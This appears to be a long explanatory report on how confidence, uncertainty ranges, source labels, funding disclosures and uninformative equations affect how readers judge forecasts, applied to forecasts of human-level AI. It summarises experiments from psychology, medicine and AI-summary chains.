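Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a business school's summary of the research, reports one exception. Participants disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably". It is odd that they disliked "probably" but not "more likely". People may hear "probably" as the speaker backing away from the claim, but this is a guess.

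These results seem to conflict with the students' preference for the adviser who said 95%, but the comparisons were different. Price and Stone's students saw two sets of probabilities side by side, one bolder than the other, while Gaertig and Simmons compared advice that admitted uncertainty with advice that did not. A reader might respect a forecaster for giving a probability at all and still be more impressed by 95% than by 75%. If so, a careful AI forecaster can write "60%" where a pundit writes "will" without losing readers' respect, but may impress them less than a rival who writes "95%".

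### Ranges around a best guess

People can rate an adviser highly and still ignore the advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons therefore measured whether participants followed the advice. They ran 12 experiments with 17,615 participants. Ten of the experiments were about upcoming basketball, baseball or American football games.

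In one of the football experiments, participants predicted the total points in each game, then saw a statistical model's best guess, for example 45 points. Half also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. For each game, participants chose whether to submit their own number or the model's, and they earned a bonus if the submitted number was close to the result.

Participants were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advice when it came with an interval. The difference went in this direction in nine of the ten sports experiments and was statistically significant in five. The effect is small, so these experiments are better evidence that intervals do no harm than that they help much.

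One of the other experiments is closer to an AI forecast. Its 3,622 participants predicted how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by 1 August 2020, a contested subject on which the public depended on experts' models. If anything, the interval again moved people towards the model's number. But the date was at most a few months away, and readers could compare the forecast with daily death counts, which have no equivalent for progress towards human-level AI.

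Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons why an interval might persuade. First, someone who knows the world is uncertain is unlikely to believe a forecaster who claims to know exactly what will happen. Second, an interval shows people whether their own guess is reasonable, and those whose guess falls outside it may defer to the forecaster. A reader who expects human-level AI in 2100 might feel pressure to defer after seeing an interval that ends in 2060.

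An interval made participants somewhat more willing to follow the advice regardless of its quality, so there is no sign that it helped them tell good advice from bad. In some conditions the adviser's numbers were random, and participants would have done better to keep their own. For judging AI forecasts, this matters more than the 3-point size of the effect. A forecaster can easily put an 80% interval around a date, and readers cannot tell from the interval whether a serious model produced it.

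### Words and numbers

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared numerical ranges with verbal statements of uncertainty. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers left in India, or the rise in global temperature since 1880. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people. One group saw only this estimate, another also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third was also told that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the average ratings across the three topics.

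| What followed the estimate | Perceived uncertainty of the number | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Numerical range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Over five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, van der Bles and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty about a number caused only small decreases in trust, mostly when the uncertainty was stated verbally. In one experiment, a range made people see the number as more uncertain, as it should, but did not significantly reduce their trust in the number and left their trust in the writers unchanged. A verbal statement reduced both. In a second experiment, the verbal statement again reduced trust in the number, but not in the writers.

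AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* covers this research and says that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public "is fine". That is a fair summary of the experiments, but they tested uncertainty about present facts, such as how many tigers there are. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish this from uncertainty about the future, which nobody can yet resolve. A reader may accept an imprecise tiger count and still think that a thirty-year range for human-level AI shows that the forecaster has no idea.

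The verbal statement might have done more damage because it was vague. The numerical range extended less than 5% either side of the estimate, while "somewhat higher or lower" could suggest a much wider range. To test this, van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the numerical range in their second experiment, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". The size of the stated uncertainty did not significantly affect how uncertain people thought the number was, though the effect was close to significant. Words still made the number seem more uncertain than a numerical range did, at every size.

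Gaertig and Simmons likewise found that 75% and 95% intervals had similar effects on whether people followed advice. This is worrying for anyone who publishes a timeline as a range, because much of the information is in the width. Someone who gives 2030 to 2040 claims to know far more than someone who gives 2030 to 2080. But in both sets of experiments each participant saw intervals of only one width, and few people know how precise an unemployment figure ought to be. Readers may judge width better when the forecast is in years, or when they can compare two forecasters.

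When several forecasters agree, people may also combine their forecasts differently depending on whether they are expressed in words or numbers. People who hear two advisers call an event "likely" might conclude that it is "very likely", while people who hear two advisers say 60% might stay near 60%. One possible reason is that people can average two numbers more easily than two words, so they may treat the second "likely" as a further reason to believe the event will happen. None of the experiments described here tested this.

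When two forecasts agree, readers can be right either to become more confident or to keep the same estimate. If two forecasters start from even odds and each reaches 60% from separate evidence, someone who has heard both should believe about 69%. If both relied on the same survey, the combined estimate should stay at 60%. Readers can't tell which case applies from whether a forecast is worded as "likely" or "60%", so several articles that all call human-level AI "likely" by some date could leave readers more certain than any of the writers.

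### Which readers confidence impresses

Readers prefer confident advisers on average, but some prefer less confident ones. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

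Participants who did poorly on the test took high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, and thought moderately confident forecasters were more expert. The difference disappeared when the situation suggested that certainty was possible. The predictions concerned financial advice, product performance and sport.

In Price and Stone's third experiment, by contrast, students who scored higher on "need for cognition", roughly how much a person enjoys thinking, were, if anything, more drawn to the overconfident adviser. The two traits differ, since someone can enjoy thinking and still give the 10-cent answer. But the differing results are a reason not to assume that thoughtful people are immune to a confident tone.

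If Palmeira and Heath are right, a date for human-level AI stated without hedging should impress casual readers and put off many who follow forecasting closely. The exception for situations that allow certainty may also matter, because a reader who thinks AI progress follows from computing power almost as reliably as an eclipse follows from orbits would see nothing suspicious in a confident date. Two equally reflective readers could then judge the same forecaster differently because they disagree about how predictable AI is.

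Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Forecasters could seem more expert even with lower average confidence, as long as it varied more. This is reasonable to a point, because someone who says 90% about one benchmark and 40% about another appears to be distinguishing between easy and hard cases. But forecasters can easily fake this variation, and it is informative only if the 90% predictions come true more often than the 40% ones. A reader who sees a single timeline has no variation to assess.

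Readers' preference for confident forecasters also depends on what they hope will happen. Stavrova and Evans asked 144 Americans to imagine owning a small clothing business and hiring two analysts to forecast next year's sales. When the more confident analyst also predicted the larger increase, participants preferred that analyst, with an average of 6.61 on a scale from 1 to 9 where 5 meant no preference. When the more confident analyst predicted the smaller increase, the average was 5.31, which was not reliably different from 5.

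This was a weak test of the effect of confidence, because the analysts were 80% and 76% certain, while their forecasts were 5% and 1% growth. The participants may have ignored the 4-point difference in certainty because they cared more about the difference in growth. Even so, AI forecasts are good news to some readers and bad news to others, so a confident prediction that AI will soon translate perfectly may seem more credible to an investor than to a translator.

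### When readers learn whether the adviser was right

Expressing confidence can hurt a forecaster's credibility if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested the effect of confidence in 2007 and 2008 with invented eyewitness testimony, as Sah and colleagues describe. A mistake greatly damaged the credibility of a confident witness, but did less damage to that of a witness who had expressed doubt. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people presume a speaker's confidence is justified until they have evidence about whether it is.

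Sah and colleagues tried to explain why confidence had backfired in these experiments but not in Price and Stone's. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Each participant had an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser named a ten-pound range and was either about 95% or about 30% confident in it. For the first five photographs, participants learned each person's true weight, and the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time. A second experiment, with 377 people, included a similar condition. The table shows how credible participants found each adviser.

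| Adviser | First experiment | Second experiment, with free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unsure and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |
| Unsure and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |

Accuracy mattered far more than confidence. In both experiments, confidence made things worse for advisers who were wrong. It helped those who were right a little in the first experiment and made no reliable difference for them in the second.

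Other participants in the second experiment received no feedback, and they could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. They rated confident advisers as somewhat more credible than unsure ones (3.54 against 3.20). Confidence had a larger effect on their estimates, which they moved 93% of the way to a confident adviser's answer but only 60% of the way to an unsure adviser's. A survey that only measures how much people say they trust an AI forecaster could therefore miss much of the influence of a confident tone.

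Part of that influence is reasonable. An adviser who is 30% confident in a range thinks the weight is probably outside it, so people should adjust their own estimates less in response. The influence is harmful when an adviser claims 95% confidence that their accuracy doesn't justify, and nobody could detect this without feedback.

A third group could pay one lottery ticket before each photograph to learn how accurate the adviser was on it. They could earn at most two tickets per photograph, so many sensible people would decline, and participants bought feedback only about 22% of the times they could. They bought it less often about confident advisers (0.63 times out of five on average) than about unsure ones (1.58 times). Participants who never bought feedback followed confident advisers much more than unsure ones. Those who bought it followed both equally, although people who choose to check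 may differ from the rest in other ways.

Confidence added credibility and also made people less likely to check. The effect on checking is the finding about confidence most relevant to whether readers notice weak reasoning. Sah and colleagues' participants could check only answers, not reasons. I think readers would probably also examine the rationale less carefully when an AI forecaster sounds sure, but no experiment described here tested this.

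### Why feedback rarely corrects long-range AI forecasts

In the photograph experiments, participants who received feedback learned the correct answer within seconds, five times in a row, and nobody could dispute it. A reader of a forecast about human-level AI in 2045 will get no such feedback for years, and so is in the same position as the group that received none.

When the forecast date arrives, the reader gets one result. Suppose a forecaster claims 95% confidence, and a reader thinks it equally likely that the forecaster's 95% claims come true 95% of the time or only 75% of the time. If the prediction comes true, the chance that the forecaster is overconfident falls only from 50% to 44%. A miss raises it to 83%, but with a 2045 forecast, the reader learns of a miss only at the end of 2045, after people have made the decisions that depended on the forecast.

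Getting feedback on AI forecasts also takes effort, because someone has to find the old prediction, work out what it meant and decide whether it happened. Forecasters can reword a prediction in the meantime, as Anthropic has done with its timeline. If readers behave like the participants who had to pay for feedback, they will check the forecasters who sound most certain the least.

Short-range predictions could expose an overconfident forecaster sooner, but only if the forecaster makes them and states them clearly enough to be proved wrong, and readers keep track of the results.

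### Forecasts that pass through AI systems

Many people now read AI-written summaries, sometimes made from other summaries. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a version of the telephone game to study how this changes a text. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and told it to pass the important parts to the next AI system, repeating this 100 times in each chain.

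The study tracked 26 details in one of the texts, a news article about library renovations, and about nine survived on average. Hedges such as "likely to increase" were among the first details lost, with a half-life of one step, so a claim could survive without its qualification. Percentages lasted only one to three steps.

In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very hesitant to absolutely certain. Their initial assertiveness scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all ten versions had converged on about 4.4.

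People who read relayed texts found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts and found them less balanced. Ordinary news stories don't pass through 100 AI systems, and all the chains used the same model. But the news article lost most of its details within the first 20 steps, and the hedges disappeared almost immediately, so short chains may have some of these effects.

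For an AI forecast, the convergence may be worse than a loss of caution alone. A reckless prediction could end up sounding measured, which would hide overconfidence that reflective readers might otherwise have noticed, and a tentative guess could end up sounding like a considered view. In both cases, readers would lose expressed confidence as a cue, however well or badly they use it.

### One belief about AGI in four wordings

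Suppose a forecaster thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, has a 10% chance of arriving before 2029, a 50% chance by the end of 2035 and a 90% chance by the end of 2060. The table shows four ways to write this down and how the experiments suggest each would affect the forecaster's credibility. These effects are inferences from the experiments above, which tested forecasts and estimates about sport, finance, official statistics and strangers' weights, but not AI.

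| Wording | While the outcome is unknown | If 2036 begins without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI will arrive in 2035." | High with many readers, lower with reflective ones | Large loss |
| "My median is 2035, with an 80% interval from 2029 to 2060." | About as high as for the flat date, perhaps slightly higher | Little loss |
| "AGI could arrive by 2035." | Unclear, perhaps somewhat lower | Little loss, because the claim has not clearly failed |
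| "I am not sure, but AGI will arrive in 2035." | Lower than for the flat date | Smaller loss than for the flat date |

The flat date misstates the forecaster's belief more than the other wordings do. It sounds certain, yet the forecaster gives 2035 itself perhaps a 6% chance. Readers may also be least inclined to check this wording, and if the forecast is wrong, its author faces no consequences until 2036.

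A median with an interval is the most faithful way to express a forecast, and the experiments give forecasters little reason to avoid it. The main doubt is whether the findings apply to very wide intervals. Gaertig and Simmons used intervals narrow enough to help someone guess a football score, while a range of 31 years covers most of a career. Some readers may take a range that wide as a sign of honesty and others as a sign of ignorance.

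Readers' response to "could arrive by 2035" is the hardest to predict, because none of these experiments tested "could" in a forecast. The closest wording tested was the statement that unemployment "could be somewhat higher or lower", which reduced trust in the number. That statement qualified an estimate, whereas "could arrive by 2035" doesn't give one. It fits a 5% chance as well as a 50% chance, so readers can't tell how likely the forecaster thinks it is, and no outcome would show that the forecaster was wrong.

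Saying "I am not sure, but" would probably make a forecaster seem less credible without telling readers whether the doubt is about one year or thirty. A forecaster who wants to be both honest and believed would do better to leave out the phrase and state the interval. An AI summary may still drop the interval. In the relayed news article, dates were retained longer than percentages, so some readers could see the median and interval reduced to "AGI is expected in 2035".

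## Experiments and surveys on who issues the forecast

Readers may judge the forecast "AGI is expected in 2035" differently depending on whether it comes from a Nobel laureate, an AI company or an unknown blogger. They may accept weak reasoning because the source is prestigious, or reject sound reasoning because the source has something to gain. Testing for these errors requires varying both the source and the quality of the reasoning in the same experiment, which few researchers have done. The two most useful experiments used summaries of drug trials and comments on news articles. Several others varied only the source, and two of those concerned AI, but none used a capability forecast.

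### Fallacies under human and AI labels

In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues asked 505 American adults to rate the logic of comments on news articles from 1 (not at all accurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Each participant read 32 comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy. The eight kinds of fallacy included the appeal to authority, which treats a claim as true simply because an expert said so, and the hasty generalisation from a few cases. Every article had both a sound and a fallacious comment, shown to different participants, so the two kinds of comment covered the same topics.

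Each of four groups was told at the start that the comments came from a different source: a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. A fifth group was told nothing about the source. People had actually written all the comments with help from AI. The table shows the average ratings. Trust in the commenter is also rated from 1 to 5.

| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap | Trust in the commenter |
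|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | 2.83 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 3.69 |

The "human" label cut the gap between the ratings of sound and fallacious comments by about 70%, almost entirely by raising the ratings of the fallacious ones. The invented example of the prestigious institute follows the same pattern.

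Participants rated sound comments about as highly when they thought an AI had written them as when the comments had no label, so the "AI" label did not lead to the opposite error of underrating good arguments.

The large effect of the "human" label is odd, because people normally assume that comments under a news article were written by other people, so the label should have told them little. Nahar and colleagues suggest that a reassuring label made participants read less carefully. The groups with the two mainly human labels finished in about 25 minutes on average, compared with 28 for the others. Careless readers may rate every comment at about 3.5, which would raise the ratings of fallacious comments and leave those of sound ones roughly unchanged. But three minutes over 32 comments is only about six seconds each, which seems too little to explain the loss of most of the gap between the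 two ratings. The result needs replication before anyone relies on its size.

Participants did not notice that they were doing worse. Those who saw a label were about equally confident in their ratings whichever label they saw. Participants missed the most fallacies under the two mainly human labels, yet they ranked those labels highest and having no label lowest.

Participants gave relatively high ratings to hasty generalisations and to false dilemmas, which present only two options when there are more. They were better at spotting slippery slopes and appeals to the majority. AI forecasts can contain both of the fallacies that participants rated highly. For example, a trend line through two test scores is a hasty generalisation, and "either progress stops or we get AGI by 2030" is a false dilemma.

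Nahar and colleagues also gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since replaced by newer models. The labels made little difference to the models' ratings. Gemini had the largest gap between its ratings of sound and fallacious comments, at 1.17 to 1.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.80 for the other two. People who saw no label had a larger gap than any of the models, so in this experiment hiding the author's identity worked better than asking an AI model to check the reasoning.

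The labels named a kind of author but gave no employer, title or reputation, so the experiment doesn't show how the name of a famous AI company would affect readers. Participants had also just read an introduction to logical fallacies, and every second comment contained a fallacy, which probably made them more watchful than people reading the news. Each fallacy was also visible in the comment itself, whereas a reader can't find leaked test questions or a missing result in an AI forecast just by reading it closely.

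### Industry funding and the rigour of drug trials

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested the opposite error, dismissing good work because of who paid for it. According to NEJM Clinician, 269 of the 503 American internists approached took part. Each read summaries of three trials of invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The trials had low, medium or high rigour, based on features such as randomisation, blinding, sample size and length of follow-up. Each summary named either no funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is the US government's medical research agency, or a large drug company with which the lead author also had financial ties.

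The physicians recognised which trials were more rigorous, had more confidence in them and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But when a drug company had paid for a trial, they considered it less rigorous, had less confidence in its results and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They trusted NIH-funded trials most. Kesselheim says in *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?* (Medical Xpress, 2012), a press release from his hospital, that physicians discounted industry-funded trials to a similar degree whether the studies were of high or low quality.

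Industry funding therefore lowered the physicians' ratings but didn't make the physicians much worse at telling good trials from bad ones. They could still have made mistakes, because people often have to decide whether evidence is good enough to act on. Suppose a physician prescribes a drug only if she rates its trial at least 4 out of 7. With no funder named, she rates a rigorous trial 5.0 and a weak one 3.5. If naming a drug company lowers both ratings by 1.2 points, the rigorous trial falls to 3.8 and she doesn't prescribe the drug. If naming a prestigious funder raises both by 0.7, the weak trial rises to 4.2 and she prescribes the drug. The gap between the trials is 1.5 in all three cases. Researchers studying how readers judge AI forecasts should therefore report the ratings as well as the gap and, if possible, ask readers what they would do.

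It is disputed whether the discount was a mistake. Kesselheim and colleagues were concerned by it because, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, they thought rigour should be a primary determinant of a trial's credibility and the funding disclosure should not. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, likewise wrote that decisions should depend on the quality of the information in the full report.

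*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's own website, sided with the physicians. A company makes many decisions that no summary could include, and some of them distort the results without making the trial look less rigorous. It might leave a negative trial unpublished, compare its drug with a weak alternative, or replace the planned outcome with one that turned out better.

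Unpublished trials show how much this can matter. Suppose a company runs ten trials of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of making the drug look effective. The chance that at least one will do so is 40%. If the company publishes only that trial, the summary can truthfully describe excellent methods, but a physician who judges the trial by those methods alone will be misled. A company can select among rigorous trials as easily as among weak ones, so it is defensible for physicians to discount both by a similar amount.

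The right size for the discount is harder to determine. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, hidden problems could justify a discount, but examples of misconduct by drug companies do not show that bias is more common in their research than in other research. A government agency or a university scientist may also prefer some results to others.

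An AI company also chooses which test scores to publish. Readers who suspect that scores are missing may be justified in giving the company's forecast a lower probability, but not in giving its written reasoning a lower rating. The physicians may have rated rigour lower either because they sensibly guessed that some decisions were hidden or because they failed to credit the methods in front of them.

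### Two medical experiments that found no discount

Doctors do not always discount industry research. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey completed by 395 Dutch psychiatrists, who were sent a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. In half the summaries, a company had funded the trial and employed the second author as a consultant. The drug beat an established treatment in some summaries, while in the others it did no better and had important side effects. The trial had the same weaknesses in every version, including a four-week follow-up and no blinding.

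On a scale from 1 to 10, the psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 with the company's name and 4.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rated the trial less credible when its result was favourable (4.29) than when it was unfavourable (5.10). Tijdink and colleagues think the psychiatrists may have known that journals publish too many positive findings.

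If readers were reasoning about the company's interests, seeing its name should reduce their trust in a favourable result more than in an unfavourable one, since a company has no reason to invent bad news about its own drug. Tijdink and colleagues found no sign of this. Readers who applied the same reasoning to AI would be more suspicious of a company that predicts rapid progress for its products than of one that predicts delays. The results from the psychiatrists are a reason to doubt that readers do this without prompting.

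In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 354 French general practitioners to read a summary of one of 75 real trials, all funded by industry and favourable to the drug. The summary either had no disclosure, named the funder, or named the funder and listed the trial authors' financial ties. Compared with no disclosure, the doctors' average confidence in the conclusion, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.2 points higher when the funder was named and 0.4 points lower when the authors' ties were also listed. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment was designed to detect only large effects, and the second result is consistent with a drop of as much as 1.3 points.

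One likely reason for the conflict with Kesselheim and colleagues is that their physicians each read about three trials with different funders, which encourages comparison, while the Dutch and French doctors each read only one summary. According to the post on the *New England Journal of Medicine* website, Kesselheim and colleagues' participants also knew that the study was about funding disclosure, whereas the other doctors did not know what the researchers were testing. Doctors may also assume that a company paid for any trial of a new drug, in which case they learn nothing new from a disclosure.

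People usually read one AI forecast at a time, as the Dutch and French doctors read their summaries. They may then overlook an affiliation in small print, or notice it without considering how it might have affected the forecast. A news article that sets a company's forecast beside one from a university would let readers compare the sources, as Kesselheim and colleagues' physicians could. A forecast under a company's own logo differs from the materials in all three experiments because nobody could miss who issued it.

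### When there is nothing to check

Researchers can isolate the effect of the source by removing the reasoning altogether. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*. They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries obscure, meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. People in every country found the scientist's statements more credible. Even very religious participants did, though their preference was weaker.

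A comparison of two sources cannot show whether the scientist's name raised credibility or the guru's lowered it. Preferring the scientist can also be reasonable, because outside an experiment, a physicist's sentence that a reader finds incomprehensible will often mean something to other physicists. If the participants made a mistake, it was giving credence to a statement they could not understand at all.

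Parts of some AI forecasts are in effect like this for a lay reader, such as a paragraph on how training efficiency scales with computing power. The difference is that other specialists can check the paragraph, and the reader may be able to find out what they thought of it.

### One manuscript under three names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an author's name influences experts who have the full argument before them. It used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua 42. Both also co-wrote the study. The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript showed only Smith's name, only Inoua's name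 or no name. The table gives the reviewers' recommendations as percentages.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65 | 25 | 8 | 2 |
| None | 48 | 28 | 22 | 2 |
| Smith | 23 | 19 | 38 | 21 |

Reviewers who saw Inoua's name were almost three times as likely to recommend rejection as those who saw Smith's. Each group had about 100 reviewers, so a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

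A recommendation to publish partly reflects a guess about how much the paper will interest readers, and a Nobel laureate's name might justify a higher guess. But reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings for whether the data supported the conclusions, even though the data and conclusions were the same in every version. A reviewer may reasonably trust Smith more to have handled the data correctly, but that doesn't change how well the data, as presented, support the conclusions. Of the experiments described here, this one shows most clearly that a prestigious name can change how experts judge the reasoning itself.

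In Petty and colleagues' experiment, the students who expected to take a new exam paid attention to the arguments and hardly any to the source. The finance paper's reviewers had at least as much reason to read closely, and far more expertise, yet the author's name affected them strongly. This may be because Petty and colleagues chose arguments that were clearly strong or clearly weak, while reviewers disagreed about the finance paper even when they saw no name, and about half of them would have rejected it. That would fit the theory that a source's expertise can bias people's thoughts about an ambiguous message. Forecasts of human-level AI are ambiguous in much the same way.

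The experiment used only one manuscript, so it cannot show whether Smith's name made reviewers worse at telling good papers from bad ones. It also cannot show which group of reviewers was right. If the paper was excellent, the reviewers who saw Smith's name judged it most accurately, and those who saw Inoua's name wrongly rejected sound work because of its source.

Names also affected who agreed to read the paper. Other researchers received invitations that named an author, and of those who replied, 39% accepted when the invitation named Smith and 29% when it named Inoua. Those who accepted after seeing Inoua's name wrote milder reviews than people who had accepted an anonymous invitation and then saw his name on the manuscript. This makes it harder to judge the effect of a name from how people received real AI forecasts. An unknown forecaster may get a kinder reception than a famous one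 because only sympathetic people chose to read the forecast.

### Who delivers a message about AI

Two experiments have varied the source of a message about AI itself. In Brodeur, Cook and Valenta's *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), a discussion paper from the IZA institute in Bonn, 2,142 American adults read that AI saves energy, read that it consumes enormous amounts of energy, or read no message. The message came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The average rating without a message was 8.5, and the table shows how much each message changed it.

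| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of the message had a large effect, while its source had almost no effect. The source mattered for only one of the many outcomes they measured, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and with so many outcomes one such result could easily be chance.

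The result applies more to news coverage of AI forecasts than to forecasts from AI companies, because the scientist's and the journalist's claims both rested on scientists' findings and neither person had an obvious interest in the answer. It therefore doesn't show that people ignore the source of claims about AI. A journalist who reports a researcher's timeline may be about as persuasive as the researcher, which is convenient for readers if the summary is accurate and harmful if it omits the qualifications.

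The other experiment did include AI companies. Meijuan Zhang's dataset for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) comes from an online experiment with 635 Chinese adults in April 2026. Participants spent 40 seconds looking at an imitation of a post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that described a risk of AI. The post came from an AI, scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science commentator. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. They also reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading.

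The public description of the dataset explains the design but gives no results. With about 106 people per source, a comparison of two sources would usually detect a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could miss a modest effect. The study varied the source of the posts and whether the risk was visible, but not the quality of the reasoning, so even a full analysis could not show whether a company's name makes people miss a flaw in it.

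The experiment also concerned risks, and a company's warning about AI is a different kind of claim from its promise of rapid progress. Some readers may find the warning more credible because it seems to go against the company's interests, while others may suspect that the company is advertising the technology's power. Readers of developers' real forecasts have the same disagreement. An experiment on capability forecasts would need to test the effect of company names separately.

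### Distrusting a company and disbelieving its forecast

Surveys often ask whether people trust AI developers, but the answers may have little to do with whether people believe the developers' forecasts. A translator might distrust an AI company's conduct because she believes its prediction that AI will translate contracts reliably by 2028, and thinks the company doesn't care that this will put her out of work. Her brother might think the people who run the company are decent and sincere, but badly wrong about how fast the technology will improve.

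Sperber and colleagues' distinction between a speaker's competence and benevolence helps explain the difference. To accept a forecast, a reader has to think that the source knows enough to make it and would not have made it if it were false. She doesn't have to think that the source will treat its workers well, test its products properly or pay its taxes. Misconduct bears on a forecast when it involves deception. If a company has published misleading test scores, readers have a reason to doubt its next forecast. Releasing a dangerous product may not give them such a reason, because the danger may only show that the product works.

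The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes a survey that asked American adults separately about scientists' credibility, prudence, unbiasedness, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. Respondents saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. In particular, they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. Opinions did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, although AI became more familiar in everyday life.

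Doubts about AI scientists' prudence are not a reason to think they overestimate what their systems will do. If anything, someone who expects serious unintended consequences probably thinks the systems are, or will become, powerful. Beliefs about credibility and unbiasedness are more relevant to forecasts, but they too are about AI scientists in general. A reader may trust a university researcher to predict progress in robotics but distrust a company's chief executive on the same question. The survey found that Republicans and Democrats disagree less about AI than about climate science, so readers may be less likely to accept or reject an AI forecast along party lines.

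The Dutch psychiatrists show that people can be suspicious of a source in general without applying that suspicion to a particular claim. Their average agreement was 8.0 out of 10 that a drug company can influence study results, and 6.9 that such funding harms the validity of research. Yet the company's name didn't lower their ratings of the trial, and those most suspicious of industry were no more likely to mark it down. A poll of their attitudes would have suggested that they discounted company research heavily. Similarly, someone can tell a pollster that AI executives are untrustworthy and then repeat an executive's date for human-level AI without questioning it.

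The psychiatrists' own dealings with industry predicted their ratings better. Those who had a recent visit from a drug company representative rated the trial's credibility 0.63 points higher, and those with a PhD or research experience rated it about 0.6 points lower. These are correlations, so visits may have made psychiatrists more trusting, or trusting psychiatrists may have agreed to more visits. People who use a company's AI products every day, or who own its shares, may likewise judge its forecasts differently from other people.

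Readers who distrust a forecast can also adjust it instead of rejecting it. If a company's predicted dates have usually been about three years too early, a reader who sees 2028 can expect the event in 2031. A survey could detect this only by giving people a particular forecast and asking when they expect the event to happen.

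## Experiments on equations, charts, detailed stories and fluent delivery

A forecast can look rigorous because it contains an equation, a chart or a month-by-month story, or because its author explains it smoothly on a podcast. These features are often informative. To test whether they impress people even when they are not informative, psychologists have added uninformative versions to research abstracts, explanations of psychology, advertisements for invented drugs, lectures and predictions about politics. None of these experiments used an AI forecast, and some of the best-known results shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the work.

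### A meaningless equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two studies from their published abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of people with criminal records. He added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects, and the equation's symbols didn't correspond to anything in either study.

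Participants rated quality from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher they rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it.

| Field of the participant's degree | Participants | Advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

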